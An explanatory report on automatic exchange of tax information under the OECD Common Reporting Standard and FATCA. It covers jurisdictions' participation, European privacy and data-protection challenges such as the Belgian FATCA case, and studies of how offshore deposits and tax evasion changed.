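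Noseda also attached a 140-page list of hacks and data breaches at tax authorities, central banks and other financial institutions. Such a list makes further leaks of tax data likely, but it is not evidence that anyone has broken into the transmission system itself. The request for figures is more persuasive. The OECD publishes how many partners each jurisdiction serves every year, and it could publish how many partners have stopped sending to a jurisdiction on security grounds without revealing anything useful to hackers. (The next section deals with the privacy claims of individual account holders.)

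### Giving in order to receive

A state that wants other countries' data normally has to supply its own. The OECD agreement requires exchange for a given year only if both sides have the necessary reporting laws in force for that year. This gives governments a reason to impose costs on their banks to benefit foreign treasuries. The main exception is the United States, which obtains data through FATCA.

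The agreement allows a jurisdiction to send data to its partners without receiving any in return, by placing itself on a list called Annex A. This suits places without an income tax, which have little use for the information and would otherwise have to protect it. A state that has not yet passed the confidentiality assessment can also send data, but may not receive any until it passes. There is no equivalent list for states that want to receive data without sending it.

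The public record may show little about a breakdown in exchange. Russia sent data to 69 partners in 2021, but the OECD table lists "No data" for each year since 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia may have stopped sending data, or the OECD may lack the figures. The table counts only what each jurisdiction sends, so it also doesn't show how many governments still send data to Russia.

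A government that wanted to stop sending account information to Russia would have two legal grounds. If Russia has sent it nothing, it can suspend the exchange for non-compliance. It could also rely on Article 21 of the Convention, under which a state does not have to take measures or disclose information contrary to its public policy. The war in Ukraine is not among the examples of non-compliance in the CRS Multilateral Agreement, although the list is not exhaustive.

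### How the holdouts came in

In 2014 the Global Forum asked all its members, except developing countries without a financial centre, to commit to starting exchanges in 2017 or 2018. By the end of that year 93 jurisdictions had done so, and only five financial centres had not: Bahrain, the Cook Islands, Nauru, Panama and Vanuatu, according to International Tax Review's *How tax transparency went global*. All five later committed to 2018. Nauru turned out to have no institutions that would need to report. The other four each sent data to between 67 and 87 partners in 2025.

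Persuading the last few jurisdictions to join mattered more than their size would suggest. EU residents' deposits in Panama and Macao grew several times over after the Savings Directive, and a handful of secretive centres could have attracted customers in the same way under the CRS. The Global Forum also looks for "jurisdictions of relevance", places outside the original group that would gain an unfair advantage by staying out, and asks them to commit to a date for starting exchanges. Thailand and Kazakhstan have begun exchanging through this process. Jordan and Montenegro were due to start in 2023 but had not by the end of 2025.

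Trinidad and Tobago, which had committed to start exchanges in 2018, had not started either. Morocco volunteered to start in 2025 but missed that date. The Global Forum then identified it as relevant and set 2028 as the latest year for it to start.

The OECD calculates that 97 per cent of jurisdictions have delivered on their commitment. This figure measures whether a jurisdiction has ever started exchanging data, so it may not reflect later failures. Lebanon began in 2018 and sent data to 60 partners in 2021. In each of the four years since, the OECD has marked it as delayed, with exchanges expected "in the near future". The Global Forum cannot fine a jurisdiction that falls behind, but it can publish the fact and offer help. Partners can also stop sending their own data, though this is a weak threat against a state that has little interest in receiving it.

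### Poorer states

Developing countries without a financial centre may choose when to start exchanging information. The OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings* gives two reasons: they have limited capacity, and they pose less risk to fair competition between financial centres. Few foreigners hide money in these countries, but the countries may lose a good deal of tax on money that their own residents keep in Europe or the Gulf. Without a deadline, they have less outside pressure to prepare.

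To take part, a country has to pass a reporting law, train and supervise its banks, build a system to process the files, and secure its tax administration well enough to pass the assessment. It pays for all this before it receives any data. A tax authority that still keeps many records on paper may find the security standards especially hard to meet.

The Global Forum offers free technical assistance. In 2025 it helped more than 110 jurisdictions, including 88 developing countries that received intensive support, according to the OECD. Its network on information security had 459 participants that year, 287 of them from developing countries, RegFollower reported. An event on computer systems for automatic exchange drew 88 officials from 33 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Global Forum Secretariat hosts event on developing a solution for automatic exchange*. Qualifying countries also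 pay no share of the secretariat's costs for running the CRS Multilateral Agreement.

Campaigners, including the Tax Justice Network, have proposed letting poorer countries receive data for some years before they have to send any. The usual objection is that the system depends on reciprocity and that other countries would ask for the same privilege. This is not very convincing if the privilege goes only to countries without a financial centre, a test the Global Forum already uses to decide which countries get a deadline. Their partners would also lose reports on relatively few accounts. Switzerland has already sent data to the United States for years without receiving any automatically.

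The legal obstacle is more serious, because the CRS Multilateral Agreement requires reporting laws on both sides and can be changed only if every authority for which it is in effect consents in writing. Willing states could avoid this by making separate arrangements under Article 6 of the Convention, which lets them set the procedures themselves. France, for instance, could agree to send Cameroon data on Cameroonian residents for five years without asking for anything in return.

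A non-reciprocal start would spare a poor country the work of regulating its banks, but the country would still have to pay to secure its tax administration well enough to pass the confidentiality assessment. Waiving that assessment as well would be much harder to defend, because a leak would put the country's own residents at risk. In a state with weak courts or a high risk of kidnapping, a stolen list of people with money abroad could be dangerous.

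Developing countries that take part receive much more information than they send. According to Bloomberg Government, they received information in 2024 on 53 million accounts, which held about 51,000 euros on average, and sent information on 21 million, which held about 21,000 euros on average.

These totals give little information about the poorest countries, however. Of the 41 developing countries that were exchanging by March 2026, the OECD table lists only 16 as volunteers that had sent data by the end of 2025. Most of the others had a deadline, generally because they hosted a financial centre or because the Global Forum considered them relevant. In Africa, eight states had sent data by then: Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Seychelles, South Africa and Uganda. Senegal was due to start in 2025 but was late.

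Cameroon and Tunisia committed to start exchanging information in 2026, and Mongolia, Papua New Guinea and Paraguay in 2027. The Global Forum expects countries that start in 2027 or later to apply the amended CRS from the beginning, so they will have to introduce the rules on electronic money and the longer reports along with the rest of the standard.

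## Is automatic exchange compatible with privacy and data-protection law?

Even if Ms Moreau declares her Singapore account and pays French tax on the interest, two governments receive her personal details and balance every year, and she cannot prevent it. Critics object that states collect such data on millions of people not suspected of anything, send it abroad and keep it for years. They also warn that hackers could steal it during that time, as happened in Bulgaria. As of autumn 2026, neither the European Court of Human Rights nor the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on bulk exchange of account data. Both have decided related cases, and a case about FATCA is pending before the Court of Justice.

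### The legal tests

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom and Switzerland, protects private life. A state may interfere with it only under a law, for one of several listed aims, such as the country's economic well-being, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights sets similar conditions and adds a separate right to the protection of personal data. Courts broadly apply four tests:

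| Test | What a court asks | The issue in automatic exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Does a clear enough law authorise the measure? | Laws and treaties do, but some state the purpose only as "tax" |
| Legitimate aim | Does it serve a recognised public interest? | Collecting tax that people owe, which few dispute |
| Necessity | Would something less intrusive work about as well? | Reporting only larger or suspicious accounts |
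| Proportionality | Does the benefit justify the intrusion? | Tax recovered, against the exposure of honest savers |

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, an authority also needs a legal basis and a specific purpose to use personal data. It may use only the data it needs for that purpose, must delete them when it no longer needs them, and must generally tell people what it does with their data.

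Sending data outside the EU requires further justification, so Germany needs it to report an account to Singapore but not to France. The simplest justification is a European Commission decision that the other country protects data adequately. Without one, the sender needs appropriate safeguards, for instance in a binding agreement between the two authorities. Failing that, it can use one of several exceptions for specific situations, including important reasons of public interest.

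### What the European courts have decided

The closest human-rights case is *G.S.B. v Switzerland* (2015). After the UBS scandal, Switzerland agreed to process a US request covering about 4,450 accounts and sent the US authorities the bank details of a dual Swiss-US national. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation of Article 8. A treaty approved by the Swiss parliament authorised the transfer, and Switzerland had a legitimate interest in settling a dispute that threatened its largest bank. The judges gave the state wide discretion because the data were purely financial and not closely linked to the man's identity. He had also been able to contest the transfer in a Swiss court.

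The ruling's view of financial data helps defenders of bulk exchange, but in that case the Swiss authorities had selected the accounts using criteria that pointed to tax offences. Nobody selects Ms Moreau's account in this way, and she gets no hearing before her data leave Singapore.

The EU's Court of Justice has mostly dealt with exchange on request. In *Berlioz* (2017), Luxembourg had fined a company for refusing to name its shareholders in response to a French request. The Court held that the company could ask a judge to check that the information was not manifestly irrelevant to the French investigation. Luxembourg then changed its law so that holders of information could challenge orders to hand it over, according to KPMG's *Tax controversy series* (2025). In 2020, the Court ruled on two cases that arose from a Spanish request under the older Luxembourg rules. It confirmed that the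 holder must be able to challenge an order directly, but held that the taxpayer under investigation need not have that right if they can contest the information later, for example when appealing against a tax bill.

The 2020 ruling suggests that Ms Moreau does not need a hearing before every transfer. But it concerned exchange on request, where an authority must first justify its interest in the taxpayer.

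In November 2022 the Court struck down an EU rule that gave every member of the public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners. It accepted the aim of preventing money laundering, but held that letting an unlimited number of people learn about an owner's wealth went beyond what was strictly necessary. Mishcon de Reya's *FATCA* (2025) mentions this ruling alongside the law firm's own challenge to FATCA. The ruling offers that challenge only limited support, because the Court left the authorities' access to the registers intact.

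### The Belgian case against FATCA

EU data-protection bodies have raised concerns about automatic exchange. In December 2015 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, warned that a purpose such as "tax evasion" could be too vague and give authorities too much freedom. It also wanted agreements to respect proportionality and limit how long authorities keep the data. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, advised in 2018 that the public-interest exception must not become the rule, and in 2021 called on member states to bring their older agreements into line with the GDPR. Mishcon de Reya's *Unofficial Summary of Decision* cites all three documents. Such guidance does not bind the courts, and governments left their FATCA agreements largely unchanged.

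A man known as JC, a customer of a Belgian bank, is an American citizen only because he was born in the United States. In 2020 his bank asked him to fill in a US tax form, and in December 2020 he and an association of "accidental Americans" complained to the Belgian data-protection authority, according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA*. The authority prohibited the data transfers in May 2023. The finance ministry appealed, and in December 2023 the Brussels Market Court annulled the decision and sent the case back to a differently composed panel. The court criticised the authority for, among other things, paying too little attention to its own inspectors, who had found no apparent breach of the GDPR.

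The new panel also ruled against the ministry, in April 2025. The main dispute concerned Article 96 of the GDPR, which preserves agreements that member states made before 24 May 2016 if they complied with the EU law of the time. Belgium had signed its FATCA agreement in 2014, and the government argues that Article 96 therefore protects it, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Décision quant au fond 79/2025* (2025) rejects this on the ground that the agreement had broken even the older rules. Its main reasons were:

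- "Tax purposes" is too vague a purpose for anyone to judge which data are necessary.
- The transfers cover Americans whether or not there is any sign of evasion.
- The agreement lets banks leave out accounts below 50,000 dollars, so sending those accounts cannot be necessary.
- The agreement sets no limit on how long the IRS keeps the data, and provides for neither an effective remedy nor independent supervision.

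The argument about small accounts is hard to answer, but the one about suspicion is weaker. The authority relied on a 2014 judgment against the blanket storage of telephone and internet records, but those records reveal whom people talk to and where they go, which is far more intimate than a year-end balance. It also cited a 2022 case in which the Latvian tax authority asked a website for data on everyone advertising cars. The Court of Justice warned against indiscriminate collection in that case, but it allowed such requests if the tax authority needed the data for a specific purpose.

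The authority also argued that it is disproportionate to report Americans whose foreign income falls below a US exemption, because they owe no US tax. But that exemption applies to earnings from work, not to the interest and dividends reported under FATCA.

Other bodies have taken a different view. Belgium's Constitutional Court refused to annul the national reporting law in 2017, and France's highest administrative court rejected a similar challenge in 2019. The panel did not impose another ban because the transfers fulfil an international commitment. It reprimanded the ministry and gave it a year to make the transfers compliant, inform the people affected and assess the risks to them.

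The ministry appealed again, and in November 2025 the Market Court referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice. The Official Journal of the European Union published them in *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026). The Belgian court asks, among other things, whether a state may transfer data without first selecting accounts that pose a risk, whether the agreement must limit how long the data are kept, and whether it matters if the United States sends back less than it receives. A ruling against the agreement could force Belgium to choose between EU law and the deal that protects its banks from the 30 per cent US tax.

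The ministry has meanwhile complied with part of the order. A few days before the year was up, it updated a public notice, SPF Finances' *Traitement de vos données personnelles dans le cadre de FATCA*, which explains the reporting and people's rights. It still planned to send the data for 2025 by 30 September 2026. In the notice, the ministry denies that this is a mass transfer, since it affects only customers whom banks have identified as US persons. That hardly answers the complaint that banks select customers by nationality instead of suspicion.

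Several governments want to settle the matter by changing the GDPR. Spain proposed amending the exceptions in Article 49, and the Council's Cypriot presidency added wording stating that transfers for international tax cooperation may be necessary for important reasons of public interest (Colliander, *Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR*, 2026). The leader of a group of accidental Americans has asked the European Data Protection Board to confirm that its limits on large-scale transfers would still apply (Law360, *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*). Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament's lead negotiator is aiming for a committee vote before February 2027. An amendment could give the transfers a legal basis, but they would still have to be proportionate under the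 Charter.

### "Jenny" against HMRC

A similar dispute in Britain has mostly been about who was paying for it. Jenny Webster, a US-born British citizen, complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data-protection regulator, in 2019. The regulator did not uphold the complaint, though it had some misgivings about HMRC's transparency (Angeloni, 2020, *HMRC wins Fatca case over data confidentiality*). In October 2021 she sued HMRC over data it had sent to the United States between 2016 and 2020.

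Ms Webster claimed at most 50,000 pounds. Her legal fees were many times that, and an undisclosed funder was paying them, according to Milford, Paines and Taunton (2024), who were HMRC's barristers. By agreement, even she did not know the funder's name. HMRC argued that the claim was an abuse of process, in effect an attack on the whole FATCA regime by hidden interests, and obtained an order requiring her to disclose the funder's identity. She did not comply, and a judge cancelled the trial date. In March 2024 the High Court refused to strike out HMRC's argument. Her solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, say that 851 smaller donors also gave a total of about 105,000 pounds, an average of 124 pounds each.

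Tax Policy Associates' *The secret campaign to block international tax transparency initiatives* (2024) suggests that the funder may have something to hide. That is speculation, and the funder's bad motive would not make the transfers lawful. None of these judgments decided whether the transfers were lawful. The regulator may still take a view, because in June 2026 it withdrew a later refusal to investigate and promised a fresh decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Threat of judicial review leads ICO to withdraw decision on FATCA complaint* (2026).

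### How far the objections reach the CRS

Tax Policy Associates feared that a win for Ms Webster would probably make CRS reporting unlawful too. FATCA and the CRS share a basic method, but FATCA is easier to challenge because it sends JC's data to a country with which he has no real connection apart from a passport. A CRS report normally goes to the country where the account holder lives, which taxes the income and whose courts can hear a complaint. Within the EU, the CRS also rests on a directive that applies to all members, so the rules on transfers outside the EU and on older agreements do not apply.

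The CRS is more open to challenge on small accounts, however, because it has no 50,000-dollar exemption for individuals. In a 2024 opinion, the Belgian authority also criticised the Multilateral Convention, the treaty on which most CRS exchanges depend, as too imprecise about its purposes.

The CRS may soon face a direct challenge. In January 2026 a Luxembourg court heard the case of an Austrian with a small bank account in Luxembourg and considered referring questions about the CRS to the Court of Justice, according to the consultancy Comsure's *The Case That Could Change CRS Forever* (2026). The article draws on social media posts by practitioners, so the details are uncertain.

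### Would narrower rules work?

Defenders of automatic exchange point out that telling a tax authority about an account is very different from publishing it. That makes the 2022 ruling on registers a weak comparison, though a leak can make a confidential report public. They also note that banks in many countries already report the interest earned by domestic customers, even when nobody suspects those customers of wrongdoing. If that is lawful, it is hard to see why Ms Moreau should have more privacy from the French tax authority because she banks in Singapore. This argument is less persuasive where the receiving state has weak courts or poor data security.

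Their third reply is that narrower rules would miss evaders. A rule that required suspicion first plainly would, because it would bring back the circularity of exchange on request. Asking for the customer's consent, as under Switzerland's FATCA agreement, would be a compromise, but most evaders would presumably refuse, and authorities would then have to request their details.

A reporting threshold is more practical. To hide 1 million dollars below a 50,000-dollar limit, an evader earning 4 per cent would need 21 accounts at unrelated banks, and few people would do that. The limit would have to apply to the highest balance during the year, because otherwise the owner could avoid reporting by emptying a single account each December. Governments would miss some small undeclared savings, but a 40,000-euro account earning 4 per cent produces only 720 euros of tax a year, even at a 45 per cent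 rate.

Notifying the account holder would hinder enforcement even less. The bank has usually asked about tax residence already, so an evader would learn little from a letter saying what the bank will report and to which country. The letter would help an honest customer whose account is about to be reported to the wrong country because of an old German postal address. A right to go to court before each transfer would hinder enforcement more, because evaders could use it to delay the reports.

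Any cut in retention periods needs to distinguish between the authority that sends the reports and the one that receives them. The receiving authority may have to compare several years of reports with old tax returns, so early deletion could protect evaders. The sending authority has less need of them. The Belgian ministry keeps the FATCA reports it receives from banks for seven years, so it will hold those for 2025 until the end of 2033. Yet it told the data-protection authority that it cannot see the contents of the files and only prepares them for dispatch. If so, it could reduce the risk of theft by deleting its copies once the time for corrections has passed.

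## Has automatic exchange reduced offshore deposits and tax evasion?

Automatic exchange has probably prevented a lot of tax evasion, which makes it easier to justify reporting the accounts of millions of honest people. In most studies, foreign deposits in tax havens fell by roughly 10 to 30 per cent relative to a comparison group as automatic exchange began, and Danish tax records suggest that evasion itself fell by more. But nobody can observe undeclared wealth directly, and deposits can fall without anyone paying more tax.

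Suppose several French residents each have an undeclared million euros at a bank in Jersey. When Jersey joins the CRS, they can respond in different ways:

| Owner's response | French residents' recorded deposits in Jersey | Tax on future interest |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the money home to a French bank | Fall | Probably paid, since the French bank reports the interest |
| Declares the account and leaves it in Jersey | No change | Paid |
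| Moves the money to an American bank through a shell company | Fall | Still evaded |
| Transfers the Jersey account to a Panamanian company | Fall, while Panama's rise | Still evaded if the bank fails to identify the owner |
| Does nothing | No change | Evaded until France uses Jersey's report |

Deposit figures therefore do not show whether money was brought home or moved to a new hiding place, and they do not change when owners declare an account but leave the money in it. There may be many such owners, since people who disclosed offshore assets through voluntary programmes did not have to bring the money home. About 500,000 people had made such disclosures by 2019, according to *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019).

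### What the deposit data cover

Most studies use quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which show, for example, how much French residents held in Jersey banks at the end of March. In 2019 the public data included such country-by-country figures for 29 banking centres, and some researchers have had access to confidential figures for more. Researchers normally leave out deposits that banks hold with one another, but the remaining deposits include the money of companies, governments and investment funds as well as households.

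Deposits are also only a small part of offshore wealth. O'Reilly and colleagues cite the economist Gabriel Zucman's estimate that they make up about a quarter of the world's hidden wealth, and in an Italian disclosure programme they made up 13.5 per cent of declared assets. An evader who uses a deposit to buy bonds at the same bank reduces recorded deposits but hides just as much wealth. Securities seem to respond similarly, though. Heckemeyer and Hemmerich found that investors based in havens reduced their holdings of OECD countries' securities after treaties on exchange on request, much as deposits in havens had fallen.

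The figures also record only the immediate owner of a deposit. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) cites earlier research in which residents of other havens are recorded as owning about 25 per cent of deposits in havens. Many of these owners are presumably shell companies.

### How the comparison works

The studies compare deposits before and after exchange begins, and use other deposits to estimate what would have happened without it. A typical regression is:

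log(D_ijq) = α + β × E_ijq + μ_ij + θ_q + ε_ijq

D_ijq is the amount that residents of country j hold in haven i at the end of quarter q. E_ijq is 1 once exchange has begun and 0 before. μ_ij accounts for differences in the normal level of deposits between pairs of countries, since the French hold more in Luxembourg than Chileans do. θ_q accounts for events that affect every pair in the same quarter, such as a financial crisis. α is a constant, and ε_ijq is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β measures the change associated with exchange, and 100 × (exp(β) − 1) converts it into a percentage.

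For example, suppose French deposits in Jersey fall from 1,000 million to 700 million euros after exchange begins, while deposits there from a country that has no exchange with Jersey fall from 500 million to 450 million. Without exchange, French deposits would presumably have fallen by 10 per cent too, to 900 million. They are 22 per cent below that level. The coefficient is log(700/900), or about −0.25, so reading it as a 25 per cent fall would slightly overstate the effect.

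This comparison is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is hard to ensure for the CRS because so many countries joined within two years that few were left for comparison. The regression also gives each pair of countries the same weight, whether it has 10 million or 10 billion dollars in deposits. An average fall of 22 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 22 per cent of the money left.

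### The main estimates

Exchange on request had already had some effect on deposits in havens. Menkhoff and Miethe (2019), in *Tax evasion in new disguise*, followed 1,397 pairs of countries from 2003 to 2017 and estimate that treaties on exchange on request reduced these deposits by 27.5 per cent, which O'Reilly and colleagues convert to 24 per cent. The effect faded, and treaties signed after 2010 had none. Deposits held by haven residents in high-tax countries also fell, which suggests that some evaders had been using offshore companies to hold money in ordinary banks. Menkhoff and Miethe also found a significant fall in haven deposits when CRS agreements took effect, but their data end only a few months after the first exchanges.

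Casi and colleagues focused on the CRS, comparing the deposits that EU and OECD residents held in Guernsey, Hong Kong, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Luxembourg and Switzerland with those the same residents held in non-haven countries. In a 2020 draft, they found that haven deposits fell by 11.9 per cent, or about 46 billion dollars, after the havens passed their CRS laws. The published article, *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2020), gives 11.5 per cent. The data run from late 2014 to September 2017, the month of the first exchanges, so they cover depositors' reactions to the new laws but not what happened after tax authorities received the reports.

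The study by O'Reilly and colleagues at the OECD covers 16 financial centres from 2006 to 2018. Foreign deposits in these and similar centres, excluding a few special cases such as the Cayman Islands, fell by 410 billion dollars, or 24 per cent, between their peak in 2008 and early 2019. More than half of that fall came in the first three years, during and after the financial crisis. In the regression above, the start of CRS exchange was associated with a 22 per cent fall, or 17 per cent if FATCA is included.

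O'Reilly and colleagues get 30 per cent if they leave out the quarterly effects θ_q, because the estimate then includes the general decline in offshore banking. But including these effects may understate the impact of exchange, because many havens committed to it at the same time and θ_q can absorb part of the response. They also count two countries as exchanging information with each other once both have started exchanging with any country, and they have only five quarters of data after September 2017.

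In March 2014, 44 jurisdictions promised to adopt automatic exchange, which made it possible to test the effect of a commitment alone. Six of them were financial centres with usable data. Over the following year, deposits held in these six centres by residents of the other announcing countries fell by about 11 per cent relative to deposits between pairs of countries where at least one had not made the promise. Some owners evidently moved their money years before any bank had to report it.

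In *Hidden Treasures*, an International Monetary Fund study, Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019) used confidential data on banks in 39 countries, going back to 1995 for about half of them. They reasoned that a tax treaty can increase ordinary business between two countries as well as discourage evasion, so they measured how much more deposits fell in havens than in other countries after exchange began. Their preferred estimate is 25 per cent, but this reads a coefficient of −0.254 directly as a percentage. Converting the coefficient to a percentage change gives 22 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 13 to 31. The estimate combines the effects of the CRS, FATCA and the Savings Directive, so it does not isolate the effect of the CRS.

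Beer and colleagues' results depend heavily on the comparison with ordinary countries. In their basic regression, haven deposits covered by CRS exchange fell by only about 9 per cent after it began, relative to haven deposits that were not covered. On the equivalent comparison, deposits in ordinary countries rose by about 29 per cent, so most of the 30 per cent gap between the two groups came from growth outside the havens. If evaders moved some of their money from Jersey to London, the regression would count it twice, as a fall in the havens and as a rise in the comparison group.

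The more recent *Tackling tax evasion*, by Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz in Economic Policy, uses confidential figures that separate households' deposits from those of companies and investment funds for some of the havens. It estimates that households reduced their deposits by 28.5 per cent, or about 70 billion dollars, and that deposits by all non-banks fell by 12.5 per cent. The fall has lasted, unlike the response to exchange on request.

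The table gives the estimates for automatic exchange, after conversion where the study reported a coefficient as a percentage:

| Study | Period | Havens | Whose deposits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casi and colleagues | 2014–2017 | 6 | All non-banks in EU and OECD countries | −11.5% |
| O'Reilly and colleagues | 2006–2018 | 16 | All non-banks outside havens | −22% |
| Beer and colleagues | 2002–2018 | 17 | All non-banks outside havens | −22% |
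| Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz | Not given in the summary | Those with a household breakdown | Households outside havens | −28.5% |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference arises because the studies cover different depositors. In the figures that Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz used, households owned about 35 per cent of the relevant deposits before automatic exchange. If households withdrew 28.5 per cent of their deposits and nobody else moved any money, total deposits would fall by 10 per cent, which is close to the 12.5 per cent that the study found for all non-banks. A fall of about 12 per cent among all non-banks is therefore compatible with a much larger fall among households.

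The estimated effect also depends on where depositors live. When Casi and colleagues excluded EU residents, their estimate rose from 11.9 to 27.9 per cent. The CRS may have had less effect on EU residents because many had already moved their money in response to the Savings Directive.

The choice of havens and dates also affects the results. In a January 2019 draft, Casi and colleagues used a different list of five havens, replacing Luxembourg and Switzerland with Macao. They found that deposits fell by about 13 per cent after havens passed their CRS laws, and by about 21 per cent when measured from January 2016, when banks in the first group of countries began collecting the data. Beer and colleagues point out that an earlier version found no significant effect with a longer list of havens. In their own study, they therefore used a statistical model to identify havens from how their deposits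 responded and from features such as low taxes and financial secrecy. Their estimates of the fall ranged from about 15 to 28 per cent.

In *The Big Bang*, Ahrens and Bothner estimate that households' assets in havens were 67 per cent lower than they would have been without FATCA and the CRS, a result far outside the usual range. They counted only assets that households held directly, so a saver who transferred an account to a Panamanian company would have contributed to the fall. The estimate is evidence that fewer people kept offshore accounts in their own names, but it does not show that evasion fell by two thirds.

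### Money moving to the United States

Some of the money may have gone to the United States, which stayed out of the CRS. Casi and colleagues found that EU and OECD residents' deposits there rose by 10.9 per cent relative to other non-haven countries once banks elsewhere began collecting CRS data. The increase was about 60 billion dollars, more than the 46 billion that left the havens in their sample. Some of the increase could have come from other havens or from the sale of securities, and some probably had nothing to do with tax.

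Other causes are hard to rule out because only one country is in this position. Casi and colleagues checked that the American economy had not grown unusually fast, and found no similar rise in other attractive banking countries. But the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in December 2015, just before the period in question, while rates in the euro area were close to zero or negative. That gave Europeans a reason to hold dollars other than evading tax. The increase was statistically significant for only about three quarters.

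Beer and colleagues found another sign of relocation. Deposits held by haven residents in American banks rose by about 25 per cent after the havens signed FATCA agreements, although the result was at best marginally significant. The agreements protected haven banks from the 30 per cent withholding tax, while the United States continued to send almost no information about the people behind shell companies. A Brazilian with a company in the Cayman Islands, for example, may have found an American account safer than before and no less secret.

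The evidence that money moved to other places is also mixed. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz found that households shifted deposits to havens that had not yet joined automatic exchange, but only in the smaller sample with separate household figures. They also found that investment firms and similar institutions in one haven increased their deposits in another after both havens had joined. This could mean that evaders were building longer chains of companies, though such firms also have ordinary reasons to hold money abroad. Some money left the banking system. Parrinello cites an estimate that 9 per cent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property.

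### What FATCA did to American evasion

An American evading tax might set up a company in the Cayman Islands and use it to buy American shares, which official statistics would record as belonging to a Cayman investor. De Simone, Lester and Markle looked for changes in this practice, known as round-tripping, to test FATCA's effects. Casi and colleagues report that the three researchers found a significant fall in share investments from havens into the United States after FATCA. They also found that investment in assets outside its reporting rules rose and that more Americans gave up their citizenship.

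A fall in shares is compatible with a rise in deposits, because the assets differ and the owners probably do too. Evasion by Americans may have declined while the United States became more attractive to foreign evaders. However, neither set of figures identifies the true owners.

Tax records can show whether people declared their money. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, studied the American campaign that began in 2008, which included treaties with havens and legal action to obtain customers' names from Swiss banks. According to a summary by O'Reilly and colleagues, about 60,000 people disclosed accounts worth around 120 billion dollars, an average of 2 million dollars each. The additional tax was between 0.7 and 1 billion dollars, less than 1 per cent of the disclosed wealth, mainly because the tax applies to income from the wealth, not the wealth itself.

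This is better evidence of compliance than any fall in deposits, but it mostly concerns enforcement before FATCA reports began. Many of these people came forward because they feared that a particular Swiss bank would name them. The records also cannot show how many others did not come forward.

### Danish tax records

The most informative study of the CRS comes from Denmark. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues analysed all the reports that foreign banks had sent to the Danish authorities, matching them to records of each person's income, wealth and international bank transfers. There were about 300,000 reports, according to their 2024 article in Naked Capitalism, *Evaluation of a new international policy instrument to curb offshore tax evasion*.

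With the matched records, Boas and colleagues could separate responses that deposit figures do not distinguish. A transfer from a Jersey bank to a Danish one shows that the owner brought money home. Foreign interest that newly appears on a tax return shows that the owner has started to declare it, whether or not the money moved. Audits based on the new reports can uncover some of those who did neither.

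Parrinello estimates the combined effect as a reduction of up to 70 per cent in Denmark's offshore tax gap, the difference between the tax that Danes owed on offshore wealth and what they paid. Deposits may have fallen by much less, because people can declare accounts without closing them.

The estimate has limits even for Denmark. The reports omit accounts that no bank reported, so the remaining 30 per cent depends on assumptions about wealth outside the data. Denmark could match only about 60 per cent of reportable passive entities to their true owners. Rich evaders are more likely to use such entities, so the study may be most reliable for people with accounts in their own names.

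Other countries are unlikely to match Denmark in closing 70 per cent of the gap. Denmark has long relied on third-party reports, and its tax administration can link them to nearly all its other information about a taxpayer. A country with poor records may be able to do much less with equally accurate reports. Scandinavians also already held relatively little wealth offshore.

The effect also depends heavily on how strongly havens enforce the CRS. Parrinello cites a 2023 study by Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage, who found that strong enforcement increased repatriation by up to 73 per cent and found no response where enforcement was weak. An average fall in deposits may therefore combine a large fall in well-supervised centres with none in others.

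A leak from Cayman National Bank's Isle of Man branch shows how much can depend on such supervision. Bomare and Collin, in *When Bankers Become Informants*, found that under the CRS the bank did not have to check or report 81 per cent of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there. That duty passed to funds, trust companies and other smaller institutions. They may have reported all of it correctly, so the figure is not an estimate of evasion, and one offshore bank may not be typical. But it suggests that arrangements like Ms Moreau's managed company, which has to report its own owner, are not rare.

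### How much offshore wealth is still untaxed?

Faye, Godar, Moura and Zucman (2025), researchers at the EU Tax Observatory, estimate that offshore financial wealth equals 7 per cent of world GDP. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman earlier estimated about 10 per cent, but the two figures are not directly comparable because researchers have revised their methods. According to Parrinello, total offshore wealth has not declined since the CRS began.

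Parrinello also says that more than 90 per cent of this wealth was undeclared before the reforms. On those figures, undeclared wealth was about 6.3 per cent of world GDP, and would now be about 1.9 per cent if every country had matched Denmark's 70 per cent reduction. Most of the change would have come from owners declaring wealth that stayed offshore, because the total did not fall. The Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* presents three scenarios based on the Danish results, and Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well.

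Comparing today's evasion with the old level of 90 per cent could give the CRS too much credit. That old level is open to question, as O'Reilly and colleagues, writing for the OECD, consider it "by no means clear" to what extent offshore deposits represent hidden wealth. They also report that much of the disclosure up to 2019 came through voluntary programmes that governments had set up before automatic exchange began in 2017. Some of the account owners who used these programmes were probably anticipating the CRS, but others may have come forward for different reasons.

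The Observatory's own work also suggests that a worldwide reduction of 70 per cent may be too optimistic. In a preliminary comparison, the wealth that havens reported under the CRS was about 40 per cent lower than independent estimates of the wealth held there. This shortfall does not measure the share that goes untaxed, because an honest owner may declare an account that a bank fails to report, and an evader may escape tax on a reported account if the home authority cannot work out who owns it.

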